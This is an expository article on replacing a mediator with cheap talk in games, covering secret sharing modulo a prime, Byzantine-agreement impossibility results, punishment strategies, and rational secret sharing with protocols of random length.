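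Suppose a player, called the dealer, wants to store the number 3 with four players so that none of them knows it. They calculate modulo 7, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 7. The dealer picks a random slope, say 2, and forms the line 3 + 2x. The secret is the line's value at x = 0, and each player receives the value at their own player number.

| Player | 3 + 2x | Share (modulo 7) |
|---|---|---|
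| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 7 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 2 |
| 4 | 11 | 4 |

One share reveals nothing about the secret. Player 1 holds a 5, and for each of the seven possible secrets exactly one slope would have produced that 5. Since the dealer chose the slope at random, all seven secrets remain equally likely. Players 1 and 2 can recover the secret together because two points determine a line. Their shares, 5 and 0, give a slope of 0 − 5 = −5, which is 2 modulo 7, so the secret is 5 − 2 = 3.

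Now suppose the players want to recover the secret, and player 3 reports 6 instead of 2, so the reports are 5, 0, 6 and 4. The shares of players 1, 2 and 4 still fall on one line, and any two of them give the secret 3. Combining the false share with player 1's gives 1, with player 2's gives 2, and with player 4's gives 5, so no line through the false share meets more than one of the others. If at most one player is lying, the liar must be player 3 and the secret must be 3. The players can therefore recover the secret without anyone having to punish the lie.

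### Why one cheat takes four players

With only three players, the same lie succeeds. The reports would be 5, 0 and 6, and the three pairs of reports would give 3, 1 and 2 as the secret. The line through each pair misses the third report, so any of the three players might be the liar.

The same reasoning extends to k cheats. The dealer replaces the line with a random polynomial curve of degree k, so that k shares reveal nothing about the secret and k + 1 shares fix the curve. Someone who wants to recover the secret looks for a curve that passes through at least 2k + 1 of the reported shares. At most k of those can be false, so at least k + 1 are true, and these fix the right curve. The honest players must be able to supply the 2k + 1 shares on their own, because the cheats may lie or stay silent. With n players, this means n − k must be at least 2k + 1, so n must be at least 3k + 1.

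This count shows how many players the curve method needs. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern proved that, in general, no other method works with fewer. Whenever n is 3k or less, some game has a mediated equilibrium that talk alone can't reproduce.

A dishonest dealer could also hand out four numbers that don't lie on one line. Ben-Or and his co-authors make the sharing verifiable by having the dealer give each player a whole line. In the example, player 1 might get 5 + 3x and player 2 might get 0 + 4x. At x = 0 these lines give the original shares, 5 and 0. The dealer must also choose the lines so that player 1's line at x = 2 equals player 2's line at x = 1, and here both values are 4. Every pair of players makes the matching comparison in private, which reveals nothing new because both already know the value. If two values differ, somebody is lying, and a round of public complaints and answers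 either repairs the shares or exposes the dealer.

### Computing on shares

Players can calculate with secrets that none of them knows. Suppose they also hold shares of 4, which another dealer hid in the line 4 + x. Those shares are 5, 6, 0 and 1. Each player can add their two shares without sending any messages, and the results are 3, 6, 2 and 5. These lie on the line 0 + 3x, whose value at 0 is the sum of the secrets, since 3 + 4 = 0 modulo 7.

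Multiplication is harder. If each player multiplies their two shares, the results are 4, 0, 0 and 4. These lie on the parabola 5 + 4x + 2x², whose value at 0 is 5. This is correct, because 3 × 4 = 12 leaves the remainder 5 when divided by 7. But three points are needed to determine a parabola, so four players again could not correct a single false share.

The players can get back to a line by sharing once more. Players 1, 2 and 3 each split their own product, as a new secret, among all four players. The parabola's value at 0 is always three times player 1's product, minus three times player 2's, plus player 3's. Here that is 3 × 4 − 3 × 0 + 0 = 12, or 5 modulo 7. Each player combines their new shares with the same weights and gets a share of 5 on a new line. Each player who shares a product must also prove, without revealing it, that it is the right one. Most of the work in the real protocol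 goes into this proof.

With addition and multiplication, the players can compute whatever the mediator would have computed, because any function on a finite set of numbers can be written as a polynomial.

### The mediator's job in four phases

In the version of chicken where player 1 is either ordinary or reckless, with players 3 and 4 again present, the group prepares a table with 30 rows. If player 1 is ordinary, each of the three outcomes fills ten rows, which matches the mediator's probability of 1/3. If player 1 is reckless, player 1 dares in every row, while player 2 yields in 21 rows and dares in nine, which matches the mediator's probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3.

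1. Each player privately picks a random number from 1 to 30, and splits it and their type into shares for the whole group. If a player shares nothing, the others use 0 and a default type.
2. The players compute on the shares. They add up the random numbers, take the remainder modulo 30 to choose a row, and look up the outcome for the reported types. Everyone now holds a share of each player's action, but nobody knows any action.
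3. Everyone sends player 1 their share of player 1's action, player 2 their share of player 2's action, and so on.
4. Each player recovers their own action from at least three shares that agree, and plays it.

As in a jointly controlled lottery, a player who picks an unfair number doesn't change the odds. Nobody can adjust their number to fit the others' numbers, because those are hidden in shares. False shares do no harm, and if one player drops out, at least three honest players remain, which is enough to finish the protocol. A player can still lie about their type or disobey their advice, but they could do the same with a mediator, and in a communication equilibrium they gain nothing by it.

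The protocol is therefore a Nash equilibrium that produces the mediator's outcome without punishing anyone. It also works against coalitions of up to k players if there are more than 3k players. With suitable beliefs about who has lied to whom, it remains an equilibrium after someone deviates.

### Why the channels must be private

If everyone heard every message, the two-player argument would apply to any number of players, and in a game without private information they could only randomize among Nash equilibria. Chen concludes that private messages are necessary to reach anything better.

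A little eavesdropping can defeat the protocols. Anyone who overhears two of the four shares in the example knows the secret. In Bárány's protocol, a player who learned both the start and R would know what everyone was about to do. In their work on cards, Bárány and Füredi explicitly assume a perfectly secure channel between every pair of players. They also assume that players don't form coalitions, which could pool their secrets in the same way.

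### Why the probabilities are fractions

Both kinds of protocol pick an entry from a finite list, so the probabilities must be rational (ratios of whole numbers), as with Ben-Porath's urns. A list with 30 entries can produce a probability of 1/3 or 0.7, but no finite list can produce √2/4.

Gerardi gets around this by averaging. Suppose that in chicken the mediator tells both drivers to yield with probability √2/4, about 0.354, and splits the rest evenly between the outcomes in which only one yields. This plan is an average of two simpler ones. Both drivers yield half the time in the first plan and never in the second. The players use the first plan with probability √2/2, about 70.7%, and the second otherwise. To choose, two players run a jointly controlled lottery. Each picks a random number between 0 and 1, and the players use the first plan if the fractional part of the sum is below √2/2.

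If all payoffs in a game are rational numbers, this method covers every correlated equilibrium. The inequalities that define the set of correlated equilibria then have rational coefficients, so the corners of the set have rational probabilities, and every other equilibrium is a weighted average of corners.

Wang (2025), in *Achieving Irrational Correlated Equilibria without Mediator*, objects that the players find out which of the simpler plans they are using, which a mediator would not have revealed. In the example, each driver's expected payoff is 5.03 before the lottery and either 5.25 or 4.5 after it. The objection is right about secrecy, but the players still want to follow their advice because each simpler plan is itself a correlated equilibrium.

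Wang proposes a protocol for at least five players that keeps the choice hidden.

1. Players 1, 2 and 3 write the desired probabilities as an average of distributions with rational-number probabilities. They cut the interval from 0 to 1 into pieces whose lengths match the weights.
2. They prepare tables of advice in code. They give the tables to players 4 and 5, and the keys to the players for whom the advice is meant.
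3. All players privately send random numbers to players 4 and 5. These determine a piece of the interval and an entry in the table.
4. Players 4 and 5 pass on the coded advice for that entry, and each player decodes their own.

The distributions in the first step need not be equilibria, because nobody learns which one the lottery picked. The method would therefore also cover games whose payoffs are not rational numbers, where Gerardi's averages may not be available.

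Wang rejects using infinitely many reshufflings because real players couldn't write them down or communicate them. But Wang's own protocol has the same defect, since the random numbers in its third step are real numbers of unlimited precision. Gerardi's lottery uses such numbers too, but its players can avoid them by settling the binary digits of the result one at a time, with a new joint coin toss for each, and stopping as soon as the digits show whether the result is below √2/2. This takes two digits on average.

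The protocol also fails to protect player 4 from cheating by player 5. Wang argues that a single mistake does no harm because everyone receives at least three copies of their advice, but player 4 receives all three copies from player 5. Player 5 can look up a different entry in the tables and send the three codes for it. Player 4 then decodes three matching pieces of wrong advice and has no way to notice.

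A player can gain from this. Suppose players 1 and 4 are the drivers, the plan is the equal lottery, and player 5 gains only from a crash. If player 5 passes on advice from an unrelated entry, player 4's action no longer depends on player 1's, and both dare about one time in nine instead of never. Until someone closes this gap, Gerardi's averages are the sounder way to reach irrational probabilities.

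## Why do three players need a punishment strategy?

Three players can't correct a false share the way four can. In the example with the reports 5, 0 and 6, each pair of reports gave a different secret, so the players know that somebody lied but can't tell who.

When every message is sent in duplicate, as in *Fair Distribution Protocols or How the Players Replace Fortune*, a receiver whose copies differ can't tell which sender lied. An honest sender who hears the complaint can't tell whether the other sender lied or the receiver made the complaint up. The method of Laclau and colleagues for four players works because a liar must contradict at least two others, whereas among three players a liar can contradict just one of the others, and the third can't tell which of them is lying.

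The players can still make lying unprofitable if they have a response that hurts the liar, whoever it is.

### A threat that needs no culprit

The game of chicken can include a third player, a friend of both drivers who doesn't drive and gets the average of their payoffs. The mediator's equal lottery then gives each player 5 on average. If the players knew that the first driver had cheated, they could agree that the second dares and the first yields, which leaves the first driver with 2. But if the second driver had cheated instead, the same response would reward that driver with 7.

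Suppose instead that both drivers dare whenever anything goes wrong. Nobody then has to find out who cheated, because a cheating driver gets at most 2 against an opponent who dares, and a cheating friend gets 0.

Abraham and colleagues define such a threat in general. Let σ be the equilibrium with the mediator, and let ρ be a strategy profile in the underlying game. Then ρ is a k-punishment strategy for σ if, for every group K of at most k players, every player i in K, every combination t_K of types in the group and every joint strategy φ_K that the group might use,

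uᵢ(t_K, σ) > uᵢ(t_K, φ_K, ρ₋K).

The left side is player i's expected payoff with the mediator. The right side is i's expected payoff when everyone outside the group plays their part of ρ and the group's members play however they like, which may include sharing their types and coordinating their actions. The same ρ must work against every possible group, so the players can use it without identifying the cheats. If the inequality holds only with ≥, ρ is a weak k-punishment strategy.

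Ben-Porath, who according to Abraham and colleagues seems to have been the first to consider punishment strategies, used a different condition. It requires a Nash equilibrium of the underlying game in which every type of every player gets less than in the equilibrium to be implemented. Any such equilibrium is also a 1-punishment strategy, because if the others play it, a single player who deviates can't gain by doing so and still gets less than in the equilibrium to be implemented.

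A punishment strategy need not be an equilibrium. Both drivers daring is a 1-punishment strategy, but a driver who expects the other to dare would rather yield. The only equilibrium of chicken that leaves all three players worse off is the mixed one, which gives each of them 14/3 instead of 5. Ben-Porath's condition therefore allows only this weaker threat, but the players would be willing to carry it out.

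### How often can a cheat escape?

A threat deters cheating only if the players catch cheats often enough. Suppose that honesty pays v, that cheating escapes detection with probability q and then pays w, and that a cheat who is caught gets p. Cheating pays qw + (1 − q)p on average. This is no more than v if

q ≤ (v − p)/(w − p).

The numerator is how much worse off a cheat is when caught than under honest play, and the denominator is the difference in payoff between getting away with it and getting caught. If the punishment is no worse than honest play, the right side is zero or less, and the players cannot deter cheating unless they catch every cheat.

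In chicken, an honest driver gets 5 and a cheat can get at most 7. If the punishment leaves the cheat with 2, cheating brings no expected gain as long as the chance of escaping punishment is at most (5 − 2)/(7 − 2) = 3/5. The sealed-envelope procedure meets this bound because a driver who fills one of the two boxes dishonestly escapes only half the time.

If the drivers can threaten only the mixed equilibrium, the bound falls to (5 − 14/3)/(7 − 14/3) = 1/7. The envelopes would then fail, since a cheating driver would average ½ × 7 + ½ × 14/3, or about 5.83. The drivers could repair the procedure by preparing seven boxes and opening six. A driver who tampers with one box then escapes one time in seven and gets exactly 5 on average. A driver who tampers with more than one is always caught.

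The password game of Vida and Forges also passes, but by a smaller margin. The payoff is 3 for honesty, 6 for a successful lie and 1.75 for a failed one, which gives a bound of 5/17, or about 0.29. A liar guesses the password with probability 0.25, which is below the bound.

### Ben-Porath's two results

The 1998 theorem, which relies on devices such as urns, compares each player's payoff with the payoff in that player's worst Nash equilibrium. Punishing each player may require a different equilibrium, so the players have to find out who cheated, for instance by opening a record of past messages.

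*Cheap talk in games with incomplete information* (2003), also by Ben-Porath, covers games with private information and three or more players. The players can send private messages and make public announcements. They can then reproduce a communication equilibrium in a sequential equilibrium of the cheap-talk game, under these conditions:

- The communication equilibrium uses rational-number probabilities.
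- Every combination of types has a positive probability, a condition that economists call full support.
- Some Bayesian Nash equilibrium of the underlying game gives every type of every player a lower expected payoff than the communication equilibrium does.

The theorem is correct, although Abraham and colleagues found an error in its proof, which concerns the length of the talk.

The last condition is hard to meet because a single equilibrium must be worse for everybody. The version of chicken with a reckless driver does not meet it. Without a mediator, the game has three equilibria, and their expected payoffs are shown here alongside those from the mediator's plan.

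| Equilibrium | First driver, ordinary | First driver, reckless | Second driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| First driver always dares, second yields | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Second driver dares, first yields unless reckless | 2 | 3 | 5.25 |
| Ordinary first driver and second driver both randomize | 4.67 | 5.67 | 4.67 |
| Mediator's plan | 5 | 5.8 | 4.1 |

Each player has an equilibrium that is worse for them than the plan, but no equilibrium is worse for both. Adding a third player such as the friend doesn't change this. Gerardi points to a more extreme case, in which the communication equilibrium gives some player less than every Bayesian Nash equilibrium does, so that player would prefer the talks to fail.

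If the players can threaten something that is not an equilibrium, cheap talk can replace the mediator in the reckless version. When both drivers always dare, a cheating driver gets at most 2, or 3 if reckless, and the friend also does worse than under the plan. Abraham and colleagues prove that three players with any 1-punishment strategy can reproduce the mediator's equilibrium exactly, in a Nash equilibrium of a cheap-talk game with finite expected length. This result doesn't require full support or a bad equilibrium, but it doesn't guarantee that players would want to carry out the threat.

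### A bystander with nothing to lose

Some games have no punishment strategy. Abraham and colleagues credit Bárány with an example showing that three players in general need one. Bárány's bystander, who gains only if the drivers crash, illustrates why.

Suppose the bystander gets 1 from a crash and 0 otherwise. The mediator's equal lottery never produces a crash, so the bystander gets 0, and no threat can reduce that. To hold one driver to 5 or less, the other must dare with probability at least 2/7. If both drivers do so independently, they crash with probability at least 4/49, so punishing them leaves the bystander better off than the lottery does.

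Suppose the three players could reproduce the lottery by talking, using private channels between every pair and public announcements. Let h be everything both drivers hear, meaning their private conversation with each other and all the public announcements.

1. Suppose that, for some h, the first driver dares in one possible run of the talk and the second driver dares in another.
2. The bystander can then send the first driver the private messages from the one run and the second driver those from the other.
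3. With some positive probability, the drivers' own coin tosses fit these messages. Each driver then sees a perfectly normal conversation, and both dare.
4. The bystander loses nothing if the attempt fails, so in equilibrium it must be impossible. For every h, therefore, at most one driver ever dares.
5. Both drivers know h. The driver who may dare knows that the other will certainly yield, and so always dares, since 7 is more than 6.

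The drivers therefore never both yield, although under the mediator's lottery they both yield one time in three. The two-player argument extends to three players because the bystander's private messages add no uncertainty that the drivers can safely rely on.

However, the bystander's chance of success may be tiny, so this argument rules out exact implementation but not ε-implementation. Abraham and colleagues show that if three players can broadcast and only one of them cheats, they can ε-implement any equilibrium with a mediator, for every ε above zero, without punishment.

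### Why approximation can fail too

With private channels alone, even ε-implementation can be impossible. Abraham and colleagues prove this with a game based on Byzantine agreement, a standard problem in distributed computing. Several parties each start with a value, and the honest ones must settle on the same value even though others may send them contradictory messages.

In the version for three players, each player privately receives a random bit, 0 or 1. Each then chooses a label, G or B, and a player who chooses G also names a bit. The outcome is good if at least two players choose G and name the same bit, provided that, if they all received the same bit, it is the one they name. After a good outcome, players who chose G and named the agreed bit get 1, and the others get 0. After a bad outcome, players who chose B get 16 and players who chose G get 0.

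With a mediator, the players report their bits, the mediator tells everyone which bit is in the majority, and they all name it and each get a payoff of 1. One dishonest player can't cause a bad outcome, because the other two still hear the same answer, and if they hold the same bit, that bit is the majority whatever the third reports.

Without a mediator, a player can tell one of the others "I have a 0" and the other "I have a 1", and support each claim by lying about what the remaining player said. Abraham and colleagues use a result on Byzantine agreement showing that, in any protocol for three players, some player can cause a failure at least one time in six. By doing so and choosing B, that player expects a payoff of at least 16/6, or about 2.67, compared with 1 for honesty. The gain is more than 1, so it exceeds every ε below 1.

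In this game, breaking off the talk gives the cheat what they want. Two honest players who act without information from each other can't coordinate for all four combinations of their bits. To be right when their bits match, each must name their own bit, and then they disagree when the bits differ. So they fail at least one time in four, and a cheat who chose B expects a payoff of at least 4.

### Why no protocol suits all payoffs

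Suppose the players of this game do have a punishment. Anyone who chooses G may now name PUNISH instead of a bit, and if at least two players do so, all three get −1. After a bad outcome, a player who chose B now gets 2M and a player who chose G loses 6M, where M sets the stakes.

The mediator's plan remains an equilibrium for every M, because a player who cheats alone still can't cause a bad outcome. All three players naming PUNISH is also an equilibrium, since no single player can change the result, and it gives everyone less than the plan does. So for any given M, three players can replace the mediator, but Abraham and colleagues prove that no single protocol works for every M.

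The proof uses weak Byzantine agreement, an easier version of the problem that Leslie Lamport studied in 1983. The honest players must still agree on a bit, but it has to be a particular bit only if nobody cheats and everyone starts with that bit. Lamport showed that if one of three players may cheat, they can't solve even this with a protocol that uses no randomness and has a fixed maximum length. Abraham and colleagues extend the result to randomized protocols of finite expected length by adapting an older argument that places copies of the players in a ring.

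1. Take any protocol for three players and make many copies of each player's part. Seat the copies in a ring in the order 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3 and so on, so that each exchanges messages only with its neighbours. All copies of the same player use the same coin tosses.
2. Give one half of the ring the starting bit 1 and the other half the starting bit 0.
3. Information travels one seat per round. In the middle of the half with 1s, the copies therefore spend many rounds seeing exactly what honest players see when all three start with 1. If the ring is long enough, they will probably decide on 1 before anything else reaches them. In the middle of the other half, the copies decide on 0.
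4. Somewhere between these two places, a pair of neighbours must decide on different bits.
5. To this pair, the rest of the ring is indistinguishable from a single third player. A real cheat who simulates the rest of the ring can therefore make two honest players disagree.

The cheat has to guess the honest players' coin tosses, since the simulated copies use the same ones, so the probability of success, q, may be extremely small. But q is positive, and it doesn't depend on M, because M doesn't appear in the protocol. The cheat chooses B, gets 2M with probability q, and otherwise gets at worst −1.

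An honest player gets 1, so deterrence requires q to be at most 2/(2M + 1). This bound is 2/3 when M is 1 and about 1% when M is 100, and it falls below any fixed positive q when M is large enough. Players who know M can choose a protocol with a small enough q.

Needing a punishment strategy puts three players at a disadvantage compared with four, who can use Forges's universal mechanism whatever the payoffs are. Three players must know roughly how much each of them could gain by cheating. If one player has a large secret bet on a crash, a protocol designed for the ordinary payoffs may not deter that player from cheating.

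### Where punishments come from

The most convenient punishment is an equilibrium that is worse for every player than the mediated outcome, such as the mixed equilibrium in chicken. Ben-Porath's theorem requires a punishment of this kind.

Players who need each other's information can also use a default as the punishment. They agree to stop talking at the first sign of a lie, and then everyone has to act without that information. In the password game, a player who has to guess gets 1.75 on average instead of 3. The default deters a cheat only if the cheat hasn't yet learned what the talk was supposed to reveal. In the game with labels G and B, the default can even reward the cheat.

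If the players will meet again, they can also punish a cheat in later games. Suppose the drivers race again with probability δ after each race, and a driver can cheat once to get 7 instead of 5. If the drivers then play the mixed equilibrium in every later race, the cheat loses 1/3 per race. The expected number of later races is δ/(1 − δ), so cheating brings no net gain if δ/(1 − δ) × 1/3 ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 6/7. If the others know who cheated and can hold that driver to 2, the loss is 3 per race, and δ needs to be only 2/5. Repetition doesn't help against the bystander, who can't get less than 0 in any race.

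Results of this kind, called folk theorems, show which payoffs players can sustain when they can punish cheating in later rounds. The threat is more effective if the players can identify the cheat, and talk can help with that. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (2025) studies players who may see only what their neighbours do. In each round, a player can send free messages to some of their neighbours, but must send the same message to everyone in the chosen group. With this restriction, no player ever learns false information, and all players learn who deviated in finite time. They then punish the deviator, and a reward phase follows.

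### Three players with public information

In *Communication, correlation and cheap-talk in games with public information*, Heller, Solan and Tomala (2012) proved that three or more players can achieve every communication equilibrium payoff through cheap talk, without needing a bad equilibrium, in games where all players have the same information at every moment. The players may move many times, and simultaneously, but each sees everything that happened before. Repeated games belong to this class, and so do stochastic games, in which the players' actions also affect which game they play next.

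Because information is assumed to be public, the mediator has much less to do. Players have no types to report or lie about, and everyone can see whether a past action was the expected one. The mediator only has to draw private advice, which may depend on the shared history. The goal is also more modest, since the result concerns payoffs rather than the probability of every outcome.

These assumptions can't be the whole explanation. The race with the bystander is a game with public information, since the drivers move once, at the same time, and nobody has a type. Its mediated payoffs are 5, 5 and 0, and only the equal lottery produces them, because a bystander payoff of 0 rules out crashes and the drivers' total of 10 then requires both to yield exactly one time in three. As the argument about h showed, plain talk can't achieve this in an exact Nash equilibrium. The theorem of Heller and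 colleagues can therefore include this game only if the equilibrium may be approximate or if the players can do more than exchange plain messages, for example by checking a record of what they said. The ε-implementation with broadcast shows that an approximate equilibrium is possible with three players and needs no threat against the bystander.

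## Why does talk that relies on punishment need a random length?

A punishment strategy, a response that leaves a cheat worse off than honest play would, deters only players who still have something to lose. In the password game, the players could threaten to stop talking and guess, which would hurt anyone who didn't yet know the answer. But the talk is meant to tell each player something, and eventually each of them knows it. If the players can predict the round in which this happens, they can cheat in that round, learn what they wanted, and ignore the threat.

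Vida and Forges gave their two-player protocol no fixed last round for this reason. Abraham and colleagues proved that three players who rely on punishment face the same problem, and that in some games every protocol with a maximum number of rounds fails.

### The secret game

Their proof uses a game about a shared secret. Chance picks a secret bit, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and hides it in a random line modulo 7. Each of three players receives the line's value at their own player number. If the secret is 1 and the slope is 3, the line is 1 + 3x and the shares are 4, 0 and 3. One share reveals nothing, and any two give the secret. Each player then names 0 or 1, with these payoffs:

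- If all three name the secret, each gets 1.
- A player who names the secret while somebody else fails gets 2.
- A player who fails to name it gets −3.

With a mediator, no player gains by lying about a share. The players report their shares to the mediator. If the three reports fit a line that hides 0 or 1, the mediator tells everyone the secret, and otherwise tells everyone 0. Two true shares and a false one never fit the same line, so a liar always hears 0 and learns nothing. The other two players then name 0. A liar who also names 0 expects ½ × 1 + ½ × (−3) = −1, and a liar who names 1 expects ½ × (−3) + ½ × 2 = −½, while an honest player gets 1.

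By the same arithmetic, always naming 0 is a punishment strategy. Against two opponents who do this, a player who knows only one share has an expected payoff of at most −½.

Now suppose the players exchange their shares directly, all at the same time, and player 3 reports 5 instead of 3. As in the earlier example with three reports, player 1 can tell that somebody lied but not who. Player 3 has heard the true shares 4 and 0 and knows that the secret is 1. If player 1 punishes by naming 0, player 3 names 1 and gets 2.

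### Why no maximum length works

A longer conversation can postpone this moment, but the players can't avoid it if the talk has a maximum length. Suppose a protocol always ends within c rounds and reproduces the mediator's outcome, so that all three players always name the secret.

1. Everyone must know the secret by round c. So there is a round b by whose end all three players always know it, although just before that round some player, say player 1, sometimes doesn't.
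2. At such a moment, the messages that player 1 has seen fit two different runs of the talk. In run A the secret is 0, and in run B it is 1.
3. Imagine that from round b on, player 2 continues as in run A and player 3 continues as in run B. Player 1 still has to name something, and can't be certain to name 0 and also certain to name 1.
4. Suppose player 1 sometimes fails to name 0. Player 3 can then cause this failure alone when run A is under way, by following the protocol until round b and afterwards sending the messages from run B. Player 2 is honest and really is in run A.
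5. Player 3 gives up nothing by doing so. The others choose their messages for round b before they see player 3's, so player 3 still learns the secret in that round. Player 3 names it and gets at least 1, and gets 2 whenever player 1 fails.
6. If player 1 instead sometimes fails to name 1, player 2 can gain in the same way in run B.

Player 3 doesn't need to know that run A is under way, because the trick doesn't lower Player 3's payoff in any other run. The punishment can't prevent the trick, since a player who knows the secret can name it and get at least 1, whatever the others do.

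The proof shows that a player can gain by cheating, but the gain may be small because the messages that make the trick work may be very rare. The theorem therefore rules out an exact equilibrium but not approximate ones. It also doesn't apply to four players, whose protocols need only a fixed number of rounds.

### The error in Ben-Porath's proof

Ben-Porath's proof of his 2003 theorem, in *Cheap talk in games with incomplete information*, used a protocol with a bounded number of rounds. Abraham, Dolev and colleagues still credited him in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (2006) with essentially proving the case in which one player at a time may cheat. In 2008, the secret game showed that a bounded protocol can't work for three players in general.

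The secret game narrowly misses the conditions of Ben-Porath's theorem because it lacks full support, since two shares determine the third. It does have an equilibrium that is worse for everyone, as the theorem requires, because a player who knows one share names the secret correctly only half the time and so expects at most −½ in any equilibrium without talk. A small change gives the game full support. With some tiny probability, the shares are now three unrelated numbers, and the secret counts as 0 whenever they don't fit a line that hides 0 or 1. The mediator's plan is still an equilibrium, and the argument with the two runs still works.

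Ben-Porath's *Correction to "Cheap talk"* followed in 2021. According to *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators*, a minor modification makes the original proof work for games with more than three players. This repairs the theorem where players need the threat least, because four or more players can reach a sequential equilibrium without it.

For exactly three players, the protocol of Abraham and colleagues, which has no maximum length, reaches a Nash equilibrium. Ben-Porath claimed a sequential equilibrium for the same case. Whether protocols that rely on punishment can achieve a sequential equilibrium in general is still open.

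### Rational secret sharing

The remedy came from cryptography. Secret sharing ordinarily assumes that enough of the people who hold shares are honest and will reveal them. Psomas, Terzoglou and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Equilibria*, stress that a security proof that relies on this assumption doesn't show that selfish participants would follow the protocol. Halpern and Teague (2004), in *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation*, asked what happens if every holder wants first to learn the secret and second to keep it from the others. Cryptographers call this problem rational secret sharing.

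In their model, the dealer signs the shares, so a holder can keep silent but can't lie. Suppose all holders announce their shares at the same moment. Silence is better than speaking if the others announce exactly one share fewer than the secret requires, because the silent holder can add their own share and learn the secret while those who spoke do not. In every other case silence is no worse, so it weakly dominates speaking.

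If everybody knows the maximum number of rounds, nobody reveals a share in the last round, so nobody has a reason to reveal one in the round before, and so on back to the first. Halpern and Teague proved that if players repeatedly discard all weakly dominated strategies, they end up revealing nothing.

This doesn't rule out every Nash equilibrium. If any two of three shares are enough to recover the secret and all three holders announce theirs at once, a holder gains nothing by keeping silent, because the other two still learn it. The secret game has no equilibria of this kind, because its players can also lie about their shares.

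Halpern and Teague solve this by making the end of the talk unpredictable. Suppose three players need all three shares to learn a secret. In a first version, each player tosses a coin and sends their share if it lands heads, and afterwards everyone has to show their coin. If nobody cheated and the secret is still hidden, the dealer issues new shares and they try again. A player with heads who keeps silent learns the secret alone only if both others also have heads, which happens one time in four. Otherwise the others notice and end the talk, and nobody learns the secret. Suppose everyone gets 1 if all learn the secret and 0 if nobody does, and a player who learns it alone gets 2. Cheating then gives ½ on average, while honesty gives 1.

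This version fails when exactly two coins land heads, because the player with tails receives two shares, combines them with their own, and learns the secret alone without cheating. In the final protocol, each player picks a bit that is 1 with probability α. The players exchange disguised pieces of these bits, so that each learns whether the other two bits are equal but not what they are. A player whose own bit is 1 sends their share if the other two bits are equal. If all three bits are 1, everyone sends their share. Otherwise at most one player does, and nobody learns the secret.

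When a player should send, the other two bits are either both 1 or both 0, and keeping silent gains only if they are both 1. The probability of this is α²/(α² + (1 − α)²). With the payoffs above, this probability must be at most ½, so α can be at most ½. At α = ½, all three bits are 1 in one attempt out of eight, and since each attempt takes five steps, the players need 40 steps on average. If learning the secret alone is worth 10 instead of 2, α can be at most ¼, and the average rises to 320 steps.

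### Hiding the round that counts

*Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* contains a faster method in which the dealer hands out shares only once. The players know that the secret isn't 0, so 0 can mark a dummy round.

1. The players compute on their shares, so that nobody sees the result. With probability α the computation hides the real secret in a new random curve, and otherwise it hides 0. All players contribute random numbers to this choice, as in a jointly controlled lottery. Each player receives a share of the new curve.
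2. All players send one another these new shares at the same moment.
3. If the shares give a number other than 0, this is the secret, and the talk ends. If they give 0, the players start another round.
4. If a share is missing or the shares don't fit together, the players stop for good.

Suppose the secret is 3, the players calculate modulo 7, and they need all three shares. A round that counts might produce the shares 6, 6 and 3, and a dummy round 2, 0 and 1. The players combine the shares by taking three times the first, minus three times the second, plus the third. In the round that counts, this gives 18 − 18 + 3 = 3, the secret. In the dummy round it gives 6 − 0 + 1 = 7, which is 0 modulo 7. A player who has seen only one or two of the shares can't tell which kind of round it is.

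Now consider a player who withholds a share or sends a false one. With probability α the round counts, and the player gets at most m, the best possible payoff from cheating. Otherwise the talk ends with nobody knowing the secret, and the player gets u(none). Honest players eventually learn the secret together and get u(all). Here α is the chance of escaping punishment, so by the usual deterrence test cheating doesn't pay if

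α ≤ (u(all) − u(none)) / (m − u(none)).

The talk lasts 1/α rounds on average. With payoffs of 1 for u(all), 0 for u(none) and 2 for m, α can be ½, and the talk lasts two rounds on average. If m is 10, α can be at most 1/10, and the talk lasts at least ten rounds on average. The odds are the same in every round, so cheating is no more likely to succeed after 20 dummy rounds than at the start.

To replace a mediator, the players hide their advice in this way instead of a single secret. Then u(all) is the payoff from the mediator's plan, and u(none) is a cheat's payoff under the punishment. In chicken with the friend, the earlier bound of 3/5 for a driver means the talk takes fewer than two rounds on average. If the drivers can threaten only the mixed equilibrium, the bound is 1/7 and the talk takes seven rounds on average. The secret game, with payoffs of 1, −½ and 2, also allows an α of 3/5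 once the players encode the secret bit as 1 or 2.

Hiding which round is decisive also allows a protocol of this kind to work for two players, which Halpern and Teague had concluded was impossible. Their argument assumed that one of the players must at some point knowingly send the decisive share. With dummy rounds, neither player knows whether the share they are sending is decisive. Two players also need cryptography for the joint computation.

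### Shorter talk with checked shares

If any two of the three shares give the secret, a silent player can't stop the others, so a cheat has to lie. The players can guard against lies by adding a check to each share. Suppose player 1 has the share h and a random number y. Player 2 holds a random number b and the value c = b × h + y, and accepts player 1's share only if the h and y that player 1 sends fit this equation. To pass off a false share, player 1 must change y to match, which requires guessing b. If the players calculate modulo a prime number p, the guess succeeds with probability 1/p.

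The players can now set α at ½ for any payoffs and finish in two rounds on average. Suppose again that m is 10. If the others detect a lie, the liar gets 1 in a round that counts, because the others still recover the secret and share it, and 0 in a dummy round. If a lie escapes detection with probability β, the liar gets at most ½ × (1 − β) + 10β on average. This is no more than 1 if β is at most 1/19, so calculating modulo 23 is enough.

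Dummy rounds are still necessary here. If every round counted, a caught liar would learn the secret along with everyone else. The liar would then lose nothing by getting caught, so even a tiny chance of success would make lying worthwhile.

### Why not add a time limit?

The players could agree to use the real secret in, say, round 50 if the talk gets that far. With an α of ½, it reaches that round less than once in 500 trillion times. A player who is honest until round 50 and then cheats gains almost nothing on average, so this is a very good approximate equilibrium.

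But suppose the players expect everyone to cheat in round 50. Reaching that round is then worth nothing. In round 49, honesty gives ½ × 1, because only a real round counts, while cheating gives ½ × 2. Everyone therefore prefers to cheat in round 49 too, and the same calculation applies to round 48 and every earlier round. Ong, Parkes and colleagues (2008), in *Fairness with an Honest Minority and a Rational Majority*, similarly distrust approximate equilibria because letting players take small gains can snowball into larger ones.

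### Simultaneous messages and known payoffs

The random length helps only if the players send their shares at the same moment. If they speak in turn, the last speaker has already heard the other shares and knows whether the round counts. This player can send a share in every dummy round and stay silent in the one that counts, so cheating always succeeds, however small α is. Halpern and Teague call their timing assumptions critical, namely that every message takes exactly one round and that players choose their own messages before reading the others'.

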